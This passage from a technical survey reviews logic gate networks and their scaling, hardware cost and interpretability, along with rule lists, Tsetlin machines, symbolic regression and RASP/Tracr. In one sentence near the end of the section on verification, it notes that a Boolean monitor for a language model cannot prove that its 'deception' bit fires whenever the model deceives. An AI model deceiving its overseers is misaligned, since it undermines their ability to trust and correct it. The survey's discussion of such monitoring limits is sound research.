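In randomly wired networks, using ten times as many gates raised accuracy by less than five points. Convolution helped far more, but the last doubling in size added only 1.3 points. The three largest networks also get some of their inputs from edge and curvature detectors that the designers fixed in advance rather than trained.

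Logic gate networks are small for their accuracy. XNOR-Net, a binary network, matches the logic gate network's 86.3% accuracy but needs about 1.8 billion gates as a circuit, 29 times as many. Each multiplication and addition in a binary network takes about eight gates, whereas a logic gate network learns the gates directly. The most accurate binary network in the comparison reached about 91%, with 87 billion gates.

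On MNIST, the best convolutional gate network reached 99.35% accuracy with 1.27 million gates. The smallest averaged 98.21%, though its accuracy depended partly on its random wiring. Petersen and colleagues trained several copies of it and reported 98.46%, the accuracy of the copy that did best on held-out training images.

### More classes

Researchers suspected that the group sum would not work with many more than ten classes, since some early networks had as many as 102,400 output gates per class. Brändle, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *From MNIST to ImageNet*, tested this with artificial data. Each example had 784 bits, of which between 5 and 40 had values fixed by its class and the rest were random. At 2,000 classes, a network with six layers of 256,000 gates beat a conventional network with three layers of 512 neurons, although each class had only 32 output gates, so the group sum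 itself can evidently handle many classes.

The logic gate network needs the right temperature, the constant that divides each class's vote count during training. On a mixture of handwriting and clothing images with 67 classes, its accuracy ranged from 56.8% to 83.4% depending on the temperature. The conventional network scored 83.5%, and a convolutional gate network scored 88.3%.

The results were different on ImageNet-32, which contains real photographs from up to 1,000 classes, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Brändle and colleagues gave both kinds of network the same binary inputs. The gate network came close to the conventional one with up to 100 classes, but no version they tested matched it with more classes. Doubling each layer to 512,000 gates made no significant difference.

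They suggest that each output gate depends on too little of the image. Each gate takes two bits, so a gate in the second layer depends on at most four input bits, and a gate in layer n on at most 2^n, which is 64 for six layers. An ImageNet-32 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, and three thresholds for each value give 9,216 bits. An output gate can therefore depend on at most 0.7% of the input, compared with about 8% in the artificial data. In the conventional network, every neuron in the first layer takes the whole image as input.

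This limit applies to each vote, not to a class's total. With 1,000 classes, 256,000 output gates give each class 256 votes, which together could read more bits than the picture contains. But the network only adds the votes, and no single vote can depend on more than 64 bits, so the network can't detect a pattern that depends jointly on more than that.

### More layers

With fourteen layers, one gate could in principle depend on all 9,216 bits of the image, since thirteen layers reach at most 2^13, or 8,192. In *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks*, An, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained much deeper networks, using near-wire starting gates and hard choices to keep training stable. Randomly wired networks still did not become more accurate with depth. With 128,000 gates per layer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57.0% with four layers, 56.0% with twenty and 55.7% with eighty.

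An and colleagues argue that random wiring leaves the early gates of a deep network with little usable information about what to change. Nearly every output gate depends on each early gate, so the gradient at an early gate is a sum of contributions from thousands of outputs. Many of these contributions have faded to almost nothing or cancel each other out.

One design gives each output gate its own separate chain of gates. In every layer, a gate takes as input the output of the gate at the same position in the previous layer and one bit of the original image. Training picks that bit from 32 random candidates. The chains never merge, so each gate receives a gradient from only one output.

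| Gates per layer | Layers | Total gates | Random wiring | Private chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 4 | 48,000 | 50.6% | 53.6% |
| 12,000 | 150 | 1.8 million | 47.9% | 56.5% |
| 128,000 | 4 | 512,000 | 57.0% | 57.3% |
| 128,000 | 80 | 10.24 million | 55.7% | 59.6% |

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy rose from 28.8% with four layers to 30.6% with eighty.

These results weaken the argument about how much of the image a gate can draw on. A private chain takes in one new bit per layer, so after 80 layers its output depends on at most 81 of the 46,080 input bits in this experiment, or less than 0.2%. Networks of these chains still beat random networks whose gates could draw on the whole image. A chain with such limited coverage must be unable to detect some patterns, but on CIFAR-10 extra coverage didn't help unless training could make use of it. Nobody has run the same comparison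 on ImageNet-32.

Depth is also an inefficient way to gain accuracy. The 150-layer network in the table was less accurate than a wide four-layer one with under a third as many gates, and An and colleagues don't claim that depth is the best use of a fixed number of gates. In a 100-layer network, 88.4% of the gates passed on the chain's previous value unchanged, and 11.4% combined it with an image bit, so an average chain carried out only about eleven real operations. The best result, 59.6%, was also below the 62.1% reached in 2022 with half as many gates but finer colour thresholds.

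### More filters

Park and colleagues widened convolutional networks instead. Their router chooses a group of filters for each image, to keep wide networks from filling up with near-identical filters. It helped on every data set they tried. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel photographs, accuracy rose from 10.55% to 13.35% at the same total width, which is still low.

Routing raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 68.56% to 70.28%. Nearly half of that gain also appeared with a random, untrained router, so part of the benefit came from splitting up the filters alone. Both figures are well below the 80.2% that Petersen and colleagues got from a network of similar width in 2024. Routing improved a fairly weak version of the design, and nobody has shown that it would improve the strongest one. Adding layers to the routed networks didn't help.

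Park and colleagues also report 62.46% on CIFAR-100, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. Their CIFAR-10 accuracy was only about eight points higher, though CIFAR-10 has a tenth as many classes. The convolutional network that Brändle and colleagues tested fell from 65.2% on CIFAR-10 to 31.0% on CIFAR-100, and the private-chain network fell from 59.6% to 30.6%. Routing isn't the cause, because the version without it scored 58.44%. The CIFAR-100 network had twice as many thresholds per colour, and fixed edge detectors that the description of the CIFAR-10 network doesn't mention. These probably helped but seem unlikely to have doubled the accuracy. The paper doesn't explain the result, so the figure is weak evidence of progress until someone reproduces it.

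### Translating sentences

*Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Bührer, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) presents a gate network that translates English into German. The network reads a sentence one word at a time, and layers of gates update its 32,000-bit memory after each word. Further layers use the final memory to produce the German words in order. Every word enters as a list of 1,024 numbers that training pushes towards 0 or 1. The output layer has 480,000 gates, 30 for each of 16,000 possible words, and each gate's output counts as a vote for its word.

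The training data contained 4.5 million sentence pairs, with a limit of 16 tokens per sentence. The table compares the result with three small conventional models. A GRU is an older kind of network that also carries a memory from word to word. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human translation.

| Model | BLEU | Words predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
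| Transformer with two layers | 5.98 | 35.3% |
| GRU | 5.41 | 34.2% |
| Gate network, relaxed | 5.00 | 30.9% |
| Simple recurrent network | 4.59 | 29.6% |
| Gate network, discrete | 4.39 | 27.7% |

Only the discrete version consists of real gates, and it scored lowest. All five scores are very low. The original transformer scored 28.4 on the same benchmark in 2017, so a network that comes close to these small models is not necessarily a competitive translator.

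Some of the tuning experiments, which used a tenth of the data, suggest problems with ordinary text. Accuracy was 23.3% with sequences of 16 tokens but 7.6% with 64, although results at 64 varied widely between runs. When Bührer and colleagues split words into pieces, as most current language models do, accuracy fell from 23.3% to 11.1%. The network was good at recalling exact words, however. When the task was to repeat the word from twelve positions earlier, it was right 64.6% of the time, against 28.1% for the GRU.

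Nobody appears to have published a larger gate-based language model since then. In October 2026, Park and colleagues still called it challenging to scale gate networks to the size of large language models.

### Speed, energy and chip area

Gate networks are fastest when each learned gate becomes part of a physical circuit, because signals then pass straight from input to answer and the chip doesn't have to fetch instructions or weights from memory. Petersen and colleagues ran their 16-million-gate CIFAR-10 network on a reconfigurable chip (an FPGA) in 24 nanoseconds per image. FINN, an earlier binary network with the same accuracy, took 45.6 microseconds, about 1,900 times as long, but on a different FPGA. On MNIST, both designs ran on the same FPGA model, and the gate network was 160 times faster, taking 4 nanoseconds while FINN took 641.

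The CIFAR-10 speed is for the network with 80.2% accuracy. Petersen and colleagues did not build hardware versions of the two larger networks, because of the labour involved. The version they built classified 41.6 million images a second but was idle much of the time, and they estimate that it could have classified around 500 million a second if data had reached the chip fast enough.

A custom chip can use less space and energy than an FPGA, but nobody can rewire it afterwards. Fieldhouse and Tang (2026), in *Silicon Aware Neural Networks*, designed one for MNIST and simulated it, though they have not manufactured it. They used an old 130-nanometre process, which has few layers of metal for wiring. Six layers of 64,000 gates proved hard to connect, so they trained a narrower network with eighteen layers of 4,000. In simulation it classified 41.8 million digits a second with 97% accuracy and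 drew 83.88 milliwatts, or 2.0 nanojoules per digit. (A comparison table in the paper gives 0.352 nanojoules, which doesn't fit the stated power and speed.)

Fieldhouse and Tang list a commercial chip that is more accurate, at 99.6%, but uses 1.1 microjoules per digit, about 550 times as much as the simulated circuit. Much of this difference arises because the chip is a microcontroller that can run many different networks, while the simulated circuit can run only one.

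Training can also take the area of each gate into account. In this manufacturing process, an XOR gate takes up 15.2 square micrometres, twice as much as a NAND gate. Fieldhouse and Tang added the average gate area to the loss, which steered training towards smaller gates. A large MNIST network shrank from 3.0 to 2.0 square millimetres, while its accuracy fell from 98.0% to 97.7%. For CIFAR-10, the area fell from 12.8 to 9.6 square millimetres and accuracy from 60.1% to 58.8%.

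Learning the wiring also makes networks smaller. Mommen and colleagues found that a single layer of 1,000 gates with learned wires scored 92.8% on MNIST, compared with 91.2% for 8,000 gates with random wires. The circuits that count the votes shrink too, since counting 100 votes per class takes a 7-bit counter and counting 800 takes a 10-bit one. However, Fojcik and colleagues, who also learn the wiring, tested networks of only one to four layers, with at most 128,000 gates in each.

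Park and colleagues estimated that, on a modern 5-nanometre process, their routed network would use about 7 picojoules per digit at 98.25% accuracy, compared with about 51 picojoules for a differentiable weightless network of almost the same accuracy. These figures also come from design software, not finished chips.

### The cost of training

None of these savings apply during training, because the network doesn't have real gates yet. In the original method, most of a gate's sixteen smooth functions need multiplication. The gate's sixteen scores, at 32 bits each, also take 128 times as much memory as the finished gate. A network of about 5 million gates took 90 hours to train on one A6000, a high-end graphics processor (GPU).

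The convolutional networks of 2024 came with software that trains up to 200 times faster per gate than before and needs 90% less memory, because it discards most intermediate values and recomputes the few it needs. The four-number gates of Rüttgers and colleagues reduce training time and memory further. Bührer and colleagues trained their translation network in about seven hours on a single consumer GPU, but they still list slower training than conventional networks as a drawback. Brändle and colleagues did not try images larger than 32 by 32 pixels, partly because of long training times.

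A developer can accept this drawback if the finished network is small and runs very often. Petersen and colleagues suggested running such networks on sensors, microcontrollers and phones. These devices can only run small models anyway, and training happens once, before installation.

### Why the savings may not reach large language models

Saving energy only matters if the model that uses less of it does the same job. On MNIST, gate networks match conventional ones with far less computation. In translation, Rüttgers and colleagues say the gate network performs comparably with 20,000 times fewer logic operations, but its discrete version scored 4.39 BLEU against 5.98 for the small transformer. It might need many more gates to reach a good score, and nobody knows how many. Researchers have measured the effect of size on CIFAR-10, where accuracy rose slowly or levelled off in most designs as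 they added gates.

The fastest results also depend on fitting the whole network onto one chip. If it doesn't fit, the chip has to reuse the same physical gates for different parts of the network and fetch each part's description from memory. The chip can regenerate random wires from their seed, but it has to store learned ones. In a layer of a million gates, identifying the source of one wire takes 20 bits. A gate with two freely chosen wires therefore needs 44 bits, including 4 for the gate's type, which is more than an ordinary 32-bit weight. Choosing each wire from 32 seeded candidates would cut this to 14 bits, but a ternary weight needs less than two.

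Language also involves work that digit recognition does not. In the translation network, the table that turns words into numbers had 16.4 million entries, while the rest of the model had 1.5 million gates, so the gates replaced only a small part of what a device would have to store. The network also had to compress each sentence into a fixed memory, whereas a transformer can use every earlier word directly. A chip for long documents would have to store that text and move it around, which is not needed when the input is a single 28-by-28-pixel digit.

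## Whether a person can read a trained gate circuit

People can read gate circuits with a few dozen gates, and software can prove certain facts about larger ones. Researchers often claim more. Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) call finished circuits "fully transparent" in *Polynomial Surrogate Training for Differentiable Ternary Logic Gate Networks*, although their largest binary network has 512,000 gates and classifies only about 53% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

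### The size objection

The argument for gate networks is that they are exact. Every gate computes a known function of two bits, so the wiring diagram is the whole model. By contrast, someone explaining a dense network can usually account for only part of what it computes, and can't rule out that the rest is important. Engineers also have long-established tools for shrinking circuits and proving things about them.

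Critics answer that a million gates are no easier to follow than a million weights. In both cases a reader needs a higher-level summary, such as "this part detects wheels", and the gates don't provide one. A person computing one gate per second would need about 13 hours to process a single digit with the 48,000-gate MNIST network of Petersen and colleagues, and nearly two years to process a single photograph with their largest CIFAR-10 network.

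Supporters reply that a reader needs to know both what the parts of a circuit represent and how they affect one another, and that sparse, exact connections make the second easier to trace. They concede that the connections mean little without labels, and suggest finding the labels with a second network, as researchers already do for dense models. They also hope that simplifying a large circuit would break it into nearly independent modules, but this is still a guess. Critics add that a gate stores much less than a neuron, so a capable model might need vastly more gates than a dense model needs neurons. Some supporters would accept an enormous network if each part did one job and only a few parts were active at a time.

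For image networks, the objection seems right so far. With random wiring, a first-layer gate might compute the XOR of a pixel near the top of the picture and one near the bottom. Its function is known exactly, but nobody has a name for what it detects. A convolutional filter is easier to understand, because it takes eight bits from one small window and a table of 256 rows describes it completely. But the next layer combines the outputs of many such filters, and the reader has to work out what those combinations mean.

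### Simplifying a circuit

Trained circuits contain many unnecessary gates, and removing them can make a small circuit readable. For example, training might produce seven gates for the mail filter, where b1 indicates a link, b2 an attachment, and b3 a sender in the address book.

| Gate | Function |
|---|---|
| g1 | b1 AND NOT b3 |
| g2 | b2 AND NOT b3 |
| g3 | g1 XOR g2 |
| g4 | g1 AND g2 |
| g5 | g3 OR g4 |
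| g6 | b1 XOR b2 |
| g7 (output) | g5 |

No other gate uses g6, so it can go. The output g7 is a wire that copies g5. Gate g3 is on when exactly one of g1 and g2 is on, and g4 when both are, so g5 is simply "g1 OR g2". That leaves

(b1 AND NOT b3) OR (b2 AND NOT b3).

Both brackets contain NOT b3, which can move outside to give (b1 OR b2) AND NOT b3. This takes two gates, because "x AND NOT y" is one of the sixteen gate types. The simplified circuit gives the same answer for all eight possible messages, and a person can now see the rule.

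Some simplifications depend on what the bits mean. If one bit stands for "age over 30" and another for "age over 40", the AND of the two is "age over 40". A program that treats the bits as unrelated won't make this simplification.

*Truth Table Net* (Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues, 2024) describes a network built from filters that are always small enough to simplify thoroughly. Each filter is a small dense network that takes at most 16 bits and outputs one. After training, a computer runs each filter on every possible input, at most 65,536, and turns the resulting table into logic. In one example, a filter with four inputs and twenty weights outputs 1 only on the input 0001. It therefore computes "x3 is on and x0, x1 and x2 are off", a rule that is hard to see from the weights.

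For up to 12 inputs, the method finds the shortest formula of a standard type, an AND of ORs. For 13 to 16 inputs, it finds a compact one. A whole image circuit takes thousands of input bits, which have far too many possible combinations for this method. Software must instead simplify the circuit piece by piece, with no guarantee of how close the result is to the smallest possible circuit.

### Small tables of data

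Gate networks are most readable on tables of records, such as patients with their blood tests, because the input bits already have names. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks* (Yue and Jha, 2024) trains the gates, the wires, and the thresholds that turn numbers into bits. If a threshold moves outside the range of the data, its bit becomes constant and drops out of the logic, so training also selects features. After training, a standard algebra program simplifies the logic.

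On 20 tabular datasets, these networks had the best average rank of eight methods, ahead of random forests and conventional neural networks. Yue and Jha measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class so that rare classes count as much as common ones. They drew three of their medical networks as diagrams that fit on part of a page. The liver disease network uses five of ten features and has a balanced accuracy of 72.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

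Decision trees are still much smaller. On the hepatitis table, a tree scored 90.7% with about three operations per patient, while the logic network scored 91.1% with 57. Logic networks did clearly better on some other tables, but someone who mainly wants to read the model may prefer a tree or a rule list. Benamira, Guérand and Peyrin (2023), in *Neural Network-Based Rule Model With Truth Tables*, reduced an earlier truth-table network for census records to five rules with 84% accuracy. Both kinds of logic network can do poorly when the task is more like perception. On a table of measurements of printed letters, Yue and Jha's networks scored 69.1%, against 94.7% for a conventional network.

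Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, tried to close such gaps on the same 20 tables. They trained a dense network, the teacher, then trained the logic network to match the teacher's probabilities as well as the correct answers. The teacher might give a patient a 70% chance of disease, which is more informative than the label "diseased". The finished logic network runs without the teacher. The table compares ordinary training with the most accurate of four versions of this method. The gate counts include the gates needed to compare numbers with thresholds.

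| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, best distilled | Gates, ordinary | Gates, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disease | 59.4% | 74.9% | 3,700 | 4,600 |
| Heart disease | 79.7% | 86.6% | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| Hepatitis C | 91.4% | 95.9% | 6,900 | 4,700 |
| Stroke | 77.3% | 75.4% | 1,300 | 1,900 |
| Printed letters | 72.6% | 75.5% | 23,500 | 28,300 |

The teachers needed between 7 million and 94 million gates. Picking whichever of the four versions had the best test score on each table makes the method look better than it is. Averaged over all 20 tables, the four versions scored between 76.4% and 77.9%, and ordinary training scored 76.9%. Distillation helped a lot on a few tables but hardly at all on average.

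Suh and Jha also traced one decision by hand. Their smallest hepatitis network uses four of twelve features and scores 93.6%. For one patient with the disease, it counted eight votes for "disease" and seven for "healthy". Following the wires back from the eight votes gave the conditions

ALP > 40.62, AST ≤ 55.09 and GGT ≤ 36.22,

which are limits on three enzymes in the blood.

Anyone can check these conditions against the patient's results. They are odd, because doctors usually take high levels of AST and GGT, not low ones, as signs of liver damage. The network may have found a real pattern or an artifact of data collection, but a doctor can at least see which conditions to question. The explanation is incomplete because it omits the reasons for the seven "healthy" votes, although one more would have produced a tie, so another patient could meet all three conditions and get a different answer.

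### Circuits that update a grid

In a *cellular automaton*, every cell of a grid repeatedly updates by the same rule, which depends only on the cell and its eight neighbours. In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025) trained gate networks to act as such rules. Their first target was Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell is either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are (*The Game of Life Challenge*).

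Miotti and colleagues trained a circuit on all 512 possible patterns of nine cells, and the finished circuit got every one right. Since no other inputs exist, this amounts to a proof that it follows the rule of the Game of Life. On larger grids, it produced the game's familiar shapes, including gliders, which travel across the grid.

Of the circuit's 3,199 gates, 336 did something other than pass on an input. A patient person could work through those in a few minutes per cell, but might never notice that they count neighbours. Miotti and colleagues show the circuit as a diagram, which is much harder to understand than the rule stated in words. A designer who knows the rule needs only 26 two-input gates, 17 to add up the eight neighbours with ordinary adders and nine to turn the total into the cell's next state. Gradient descent found a correct circuit about thirteen times as large, because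 training rewarded correct answers but not small circuits.

The next task was to turn random cells into a checkerboard within 20 steps. The circuit had 22 active gates, and five remained after Miotti and colleagues removed those not connected to the output. They found by running the circuit that it also worked on a larger grid and repaired the pattern after they switched off a block of cells for a while. They also noticed that the pattern spread from the bottom left to the top right, although nothing in the design favoured that direction. Even a five-gate rule can surprise people who have its full diagram, because hundreds of cells apply it repeatedly.

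More complicated pictures needed larger circuits. A grid of coloured stripes took 465 active gates, and the outline of a lizard took 577. Miotti and colleagues say that scaling to larger tasks is challenging because training becomes unstable.

### Asking a solver

A *SAT solver* is a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. Gates translate easily into such formulas. The gate c = a AND b becomes three conditions that must all hold: c is off or a is on; c is off or b is on; and c is on, or a is off, or b is off. No two-input gate needs more than four conditions, so the formula grows in proportion to the number of gates.

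To find out whether changing up to k input bits can ever alter the output, a person can write down the conditions for two copies of the network, each with its own input, and add that the inputs differ in at most k bits and the outputs differ. If the solver finds a solution, it is a counterexample that anyone can check. If the solver proves that there is none, changing up to k bits never alters the output, whatever the input.

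In this general form, the property fails for every useful classifier. If two inputs have different outputs, changing one into the other a bit at a time must switch the output at some step, and that step changes only one bit. Researchers therefore check narrower versions of the property, such as one that fixes the first input. In the mail filter, a friend's plain message is 001. Changing one bit gives 101, 011 or 000, and the filter flags none of them, so the property holds for k = 1. It fails for k = 2 because the filter flags 100, a stranger's message with a link, which is two changes away.

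In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) let both inputs vary but considered only confident predictions. Confidence is the winning class's share of all votes, so a vote of eight to seven counts as 53%. For each network, they searched for the lowest confidence above which a small change in the input never alters the prediction. They used five tabular datasets and networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates.

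For two example networks, one with 900 gates and one with 150, the solver answered each question in under ten seconds. The search for the lowest safe confidence was harder. When the change was to a person's gender or ethnicity, the search finished within the eight-hour limit for every table except German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records. On that table it mostly failed once layers had more than 100 gates, so networks of about 450 gates could already be too hard. Kresse and colleagues also found that enlarging the last layer, whose votes the solver has to count, slowed the solver far more than enlarging the earlier ones.

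Truth-table networks make it possible to check image classifiers. Benamira and colleagues (2024) asked whether any small change to the brightness of every pixel could make a correct answer wrong. The first column of numbers gives the largest change allowed, on a scale where 1 is the difference between black and white.

| Images | Largest change | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Time per image |
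|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.3% | 95.1% | 0.012 s |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 97.4% | 66.2% | 0.065 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 49.2% | 32.3% | 0.06 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 31.1% | 21.1% | 0.04 s |

In a separate comparison, a leading verifier for dense networks averaged 96 seconds per question on MNIST and 175 on CIFAR-10, and ran out of time on 13% and 27% of the questions, respectively. The truth-table networks took 0.06 and 0.14 seconds and never ran out of time. Benamira and colleagues caution that this isn't a direct comparison, since the networks differ as well as the methods. The CIFAR-10 networks in the table also have low accuracy. A truth-table network with 84.6% accuracy needs 1.2 billion gates when written as a circuit.

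Verifying a gate circuit is still hard in the worst case. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on robust networks, cites a proof by Katz and colleagues that exact verification of ordinary neural networks is NP-complete. SAT is also NP-complete, so some circuits will be too hard for any known solver. In practice, gates help because general-purpose solvers can handle them directly and rounding errors can't invalidate the resulting proof.

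### What a proof about bits leaves out

A solver can check a property only if someone has written it in terms of the network's bits. For example, Kresse and colleagues defined fairness to mean that changing only a person's gender, ethnicity or age group never alters a sufficiently confident prediction. They proved that a German Credit network met this standard for age at every level of confidence.

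The result is strong because it covers every possible applicant. But the network could still treat young people worse by relying on a feature correlated with age, such as years in a job. The proof holds the other features fixed, so it can't detect this. It shows that the network is fair in the ordinary sense only if the definition of fairness is a good one, which a solver can't check.

The solver can also report impossible people as counterexamples unless constraints exclude them. Kresse and colleagues therefore had to specify that a person falls into exactly one category of each kind, and that nobody can be over 40 without being over 30. These constraints apply to one feature at a time, so the solver may still return a 20-year-old who has worked for 30 years. A proof can also be true only because no valid input meets its conditions. On one table of census records, the solver proved that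 networks were robust to larger changes when their confidence was above a certain level, but no valid input reached that level.

Bits are harder to connect to meaning when the inputs are images. It is easy to write a formula for "no pixel changes by more than 0.1", but hard to write one for "the digit still looks like a 3 to a person". In a table, whoever recorded the data determined what the bits mean, so a proof is only as reliable as those records. If the bits come from another neural network, as in a small Boolean monitor for a language model, a solver can prove how the monitor combines them, but not that a bit labelled "deception" is on whenever the model deceives someone.

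## Rules, formulas and programs learned from data

Some models are written as a set of rules, a formula or a program. A person can read such a model line by line if it is short and its inputs have names. Finding a good short model is hard because the number of possible models grows very quickly with length.

### Decision trees and rule lists

A decision tree for the mail filter could first test whether the sender is in the address book. If so, the message goes through. If not, the tree tests for a link and then for an attachment, and flags the message if either is present. A *rule list* puts the same decisions in order:

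1. If the sender is in the address book, let the message through.
2. Otherwise, if there is a link, flag it.
3. Otherwise, if there is an attachment, flag it.
4. Otherwise, let it through.

In a rule list, the first rule that applies determines the prediction. A reader has to remember that rule 3 covers only messages that rules 1 and 2 did not match, and this gets harder as the list grows. In *falling rule lists*, which Wang and Rudin introduced in 2015, the estimated risk decreases from each rule to the next, so a doctor can see at once which patients are most urgent.

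Most software builds trees greedily. It picks the single test that best separates the classes, splits the data, and repeats this on each part. Suppose the correct label is b1 XOR b2, and an irrelevant bit b3 happens to agree with the label 55% of the time. On its own, b1 or b2 agrees with the label only half the time, so a greedy program starts with b3. An *optimal* method instead searches for the tree with the lowest total of

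error rate + λ × number of leaves.

With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct more than 1% of the training examples to be worth adding.

Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that constructing optimal binary decision trees is NP-complete, a result cited in *RS-ORT* (2025), a paper on trees that predict numbers. A full tree of depth four has fifteen tests, and with 100 yes-or-no features there are roughly 10^30 ways to choose them. Solvers avoid checking most of these trees individually by ruling out large groups at once. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes SPLIT, a faster method from 2025 that produces close to optimal trees by searching exactly near the top of the tree and greedily near the leaves.

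Different trees can also give the same answer on every input, and the smallest of them is usually the easiest to read. Finding it is NP-hard too, but *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026) shows how to do it for small trees. The method turns the original tree into a table with a row for each leaf and a column for each test, and leaves a cell blank if the path to that leaf skips the test. A new tree is equivalent to the original if it gives each row its leaf's answer however the blanks are filled in, so a solver can look for the smallest such tree.

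Trees work poorly when the answer depends on many inputs at once. A tree that computes whether an odd number of 20 bits are on has to test all 20 bits on every path, so it needs 2^20 leaves, or about a million. A decision diagram, whose branches can rejoin, needs only 39 tests. Trees are also a poor fit for raw images and sound, because a single pixel or sound sample reveals very little. They work best on tables where a few named features carry most of the information.

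### Tsetlin machines

A *Tsetlin machine*, which Granmo introduced in 2018, learns many small AND rules without gradient descent and adds up their votes. Each input bit has two *literals*, the bit itself and its negation. Each rule, called a *clause*, is the AND of the literals it includes. Half of the clauses for a class vote for it and half vote against it.

Each clause has a counter for every literal, which determines whether the clause includes that literal. *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (2026) gives the counter 2N states. The clause excludes the literal in states 1 to N and includes it in states N + 1 to 2N. A reward moves the counter further into its current half, and a penalty moves it towards the other half. If N is 100, a single example rarely changes a clause, but many similar examples do.

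Suppose a clause for flagging mail includes only b1, the link. The counter for NOT b3 is at 100, the highest value at which a literal is still excluded, and the counters for the other four excluded literals are at 60. A friend's message arrives with a link and no attachment, so the bits are 1, 0, 1. The clause fires, but it shouldn't. Including any literal that is false for this message would have stopped the clause from firing, so the training program adds one to the counters for the excluded literals that are false, which are NOT b1, b2 and NOT b3. The first two go to 61 and stay excluded, but NOT b3 goes to 101, and the clause becomes "b1 AND NOT b3".

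When a clause fires correctly, the program tends to raise the counters of true literals and lower those of false literals. When a clause fails to fire on a message that should be flagged, the program tends to lower all its counters, which eventually makes the clause shorter and easier to satisfy.

Training might produce two clauses for flagging, "b1 AND NOT b3" and "b2 AND NOT b3", and two against, "b3" and "NOT b1 AND NOT b2". A stranger's message with a link gets one vote for and none against, so the machine flags it. The same message from a friend gets only a vote against, so the machine doesn't flag it. These four clauses match the mail rule on all eight messages.

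Real tasks need far more clauses, partly because one false literal stops a whole clause from voting. *Fuzzy-Pattern Tsetlin Machine* (Hnilov, 2025) lets a clause with a few false literals cast a reduced vote. With one clause per class, this machine correctly classified 90.15% of film reviews as positive or negative, using a fiftieth as many clauses as an earlier design. On small pictures of clothing, its accuracy was 92.18% with 2 clauses and 94.68% with 8,000. However, a clause that loses part of its vote for each false literal is counting matches, much like a neuron with equal weights, so a reader can no longer treat it as a plain AND. A single clause can also still be very long.

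Some Tsetlin machines also apply their clauses to patches of an image. *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (Shende, Granmo and colleagues, 2025) reports 98.5% accuracy on MNIST. On photographs of celebrities, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 86.56%, compared with 88.07% for a standard image network. The clauses can be displayed as images, which are easier to understand than a list of pixel conditions. Tsetlin machines are easiest to read when each bit has a clear meaning, as in text, where each bit normally stands for one word. Because the words are separate bits, though, a clause that includes "superb" doesn't fire on "excellent".

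### Formulas

*Symbolic regression* searches for a formula that fits numerical data. The user chooses the building blocks, such as +, −, × and ÷, and the program looks for an expression with few symbols and a small error. PySR, a popular tool, uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with many random expressions, makes random changes such as replacing a + with a ×, swaps pieces between expressions, and keeps the ones that fit the data well for their length.

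Suppose a stone has fallen 0, 4.9, 19.6 and 44.1 metres after 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds. The table shows three candidate formulas and their root-mean-square errors.

| Formula | Symbols | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 17.15 | 1 | 17.15 m |
| 12.6 × t | 3 | 5.7 m |
| 4.9 × t × t | 5 | 0 m |

If each symbol counts as much as 1 metre of error, the totals are 18.2, 8.7 and 5, and the correct law has the lowest total. If each symbol counts as much as 3 metres, the totals are 20.2, 14.7 and 15, and the straight line is slightly lower than the correct law. The data don't determine how much a symbol should count, so PySR reports the best formula it has found at each length.

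In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) used PySR to describe small networks inside a specially built transformer. For the XOR of the last two bits, the extracted code simplified to x + y − 2xy, which is also the smooth version of XOR in gate networks. For the larger of two numbers, it simplified to y + ReLU(x − y), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, but only 67% accurate on a task about division by three and 2% on a physics task about magnetism. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules PySR's basic operations can't express, so the benchmark favours the method somewhat.

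Symbolic regression works poorly with many inputs because the number of possible expressions grows so quickly. An expression with five operations, each an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, can be built in about 31 million ways from two variables and a constant. With 1,000 variables and a constant, there are about 4 × 10^22 ways. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave each small network only two inputs. A photograph has thousands of inputs, and nobody knows a short formula for determining from its pixel values whether it contains a cat.

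### RASP and Tracr

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav presented RASP, a small programming language for describing what a transformer can compute, in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Its *select* instruction compares every pair of positions in a sequence and marks the pairs that meet a condition, which corresponds to attention. *Aggregate* then averages the values at the marked positions. Other instructions act on each position separately, as a transformer's feed-forward layers do. RASP has no loop over the sequence, because a transformer processes all positions at once.

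*TracrBench* (2024) includes a short RASP program for sorting distinct numbers. For each number, the program first selects the smaller numbers and counts them, so 30, 10 and 20 give 2, 0 and 1. These counts are the numbers' positions in the sorted list, counting from zero. A second select matches each position with the number that belongs there, and aggregate copies the numbers into place.

Lindner and colleagues then wrote Tracr, a compiler that translates RASP programs into transformer weights. Researchers can use the compiled models to test interpretability methods because they already know the algorithm each model runs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) still uses models compiled this way. But *Tracr* (2023) cautions that compiled models are always simpler than trained ones, and that results about them may not carry over. In a compiled model,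 for example, each variable has its own dimensions, so features never overlap. Someone has to write the program first, so neither RASP nor Tracr learns anything from data.

### Transformer Programs

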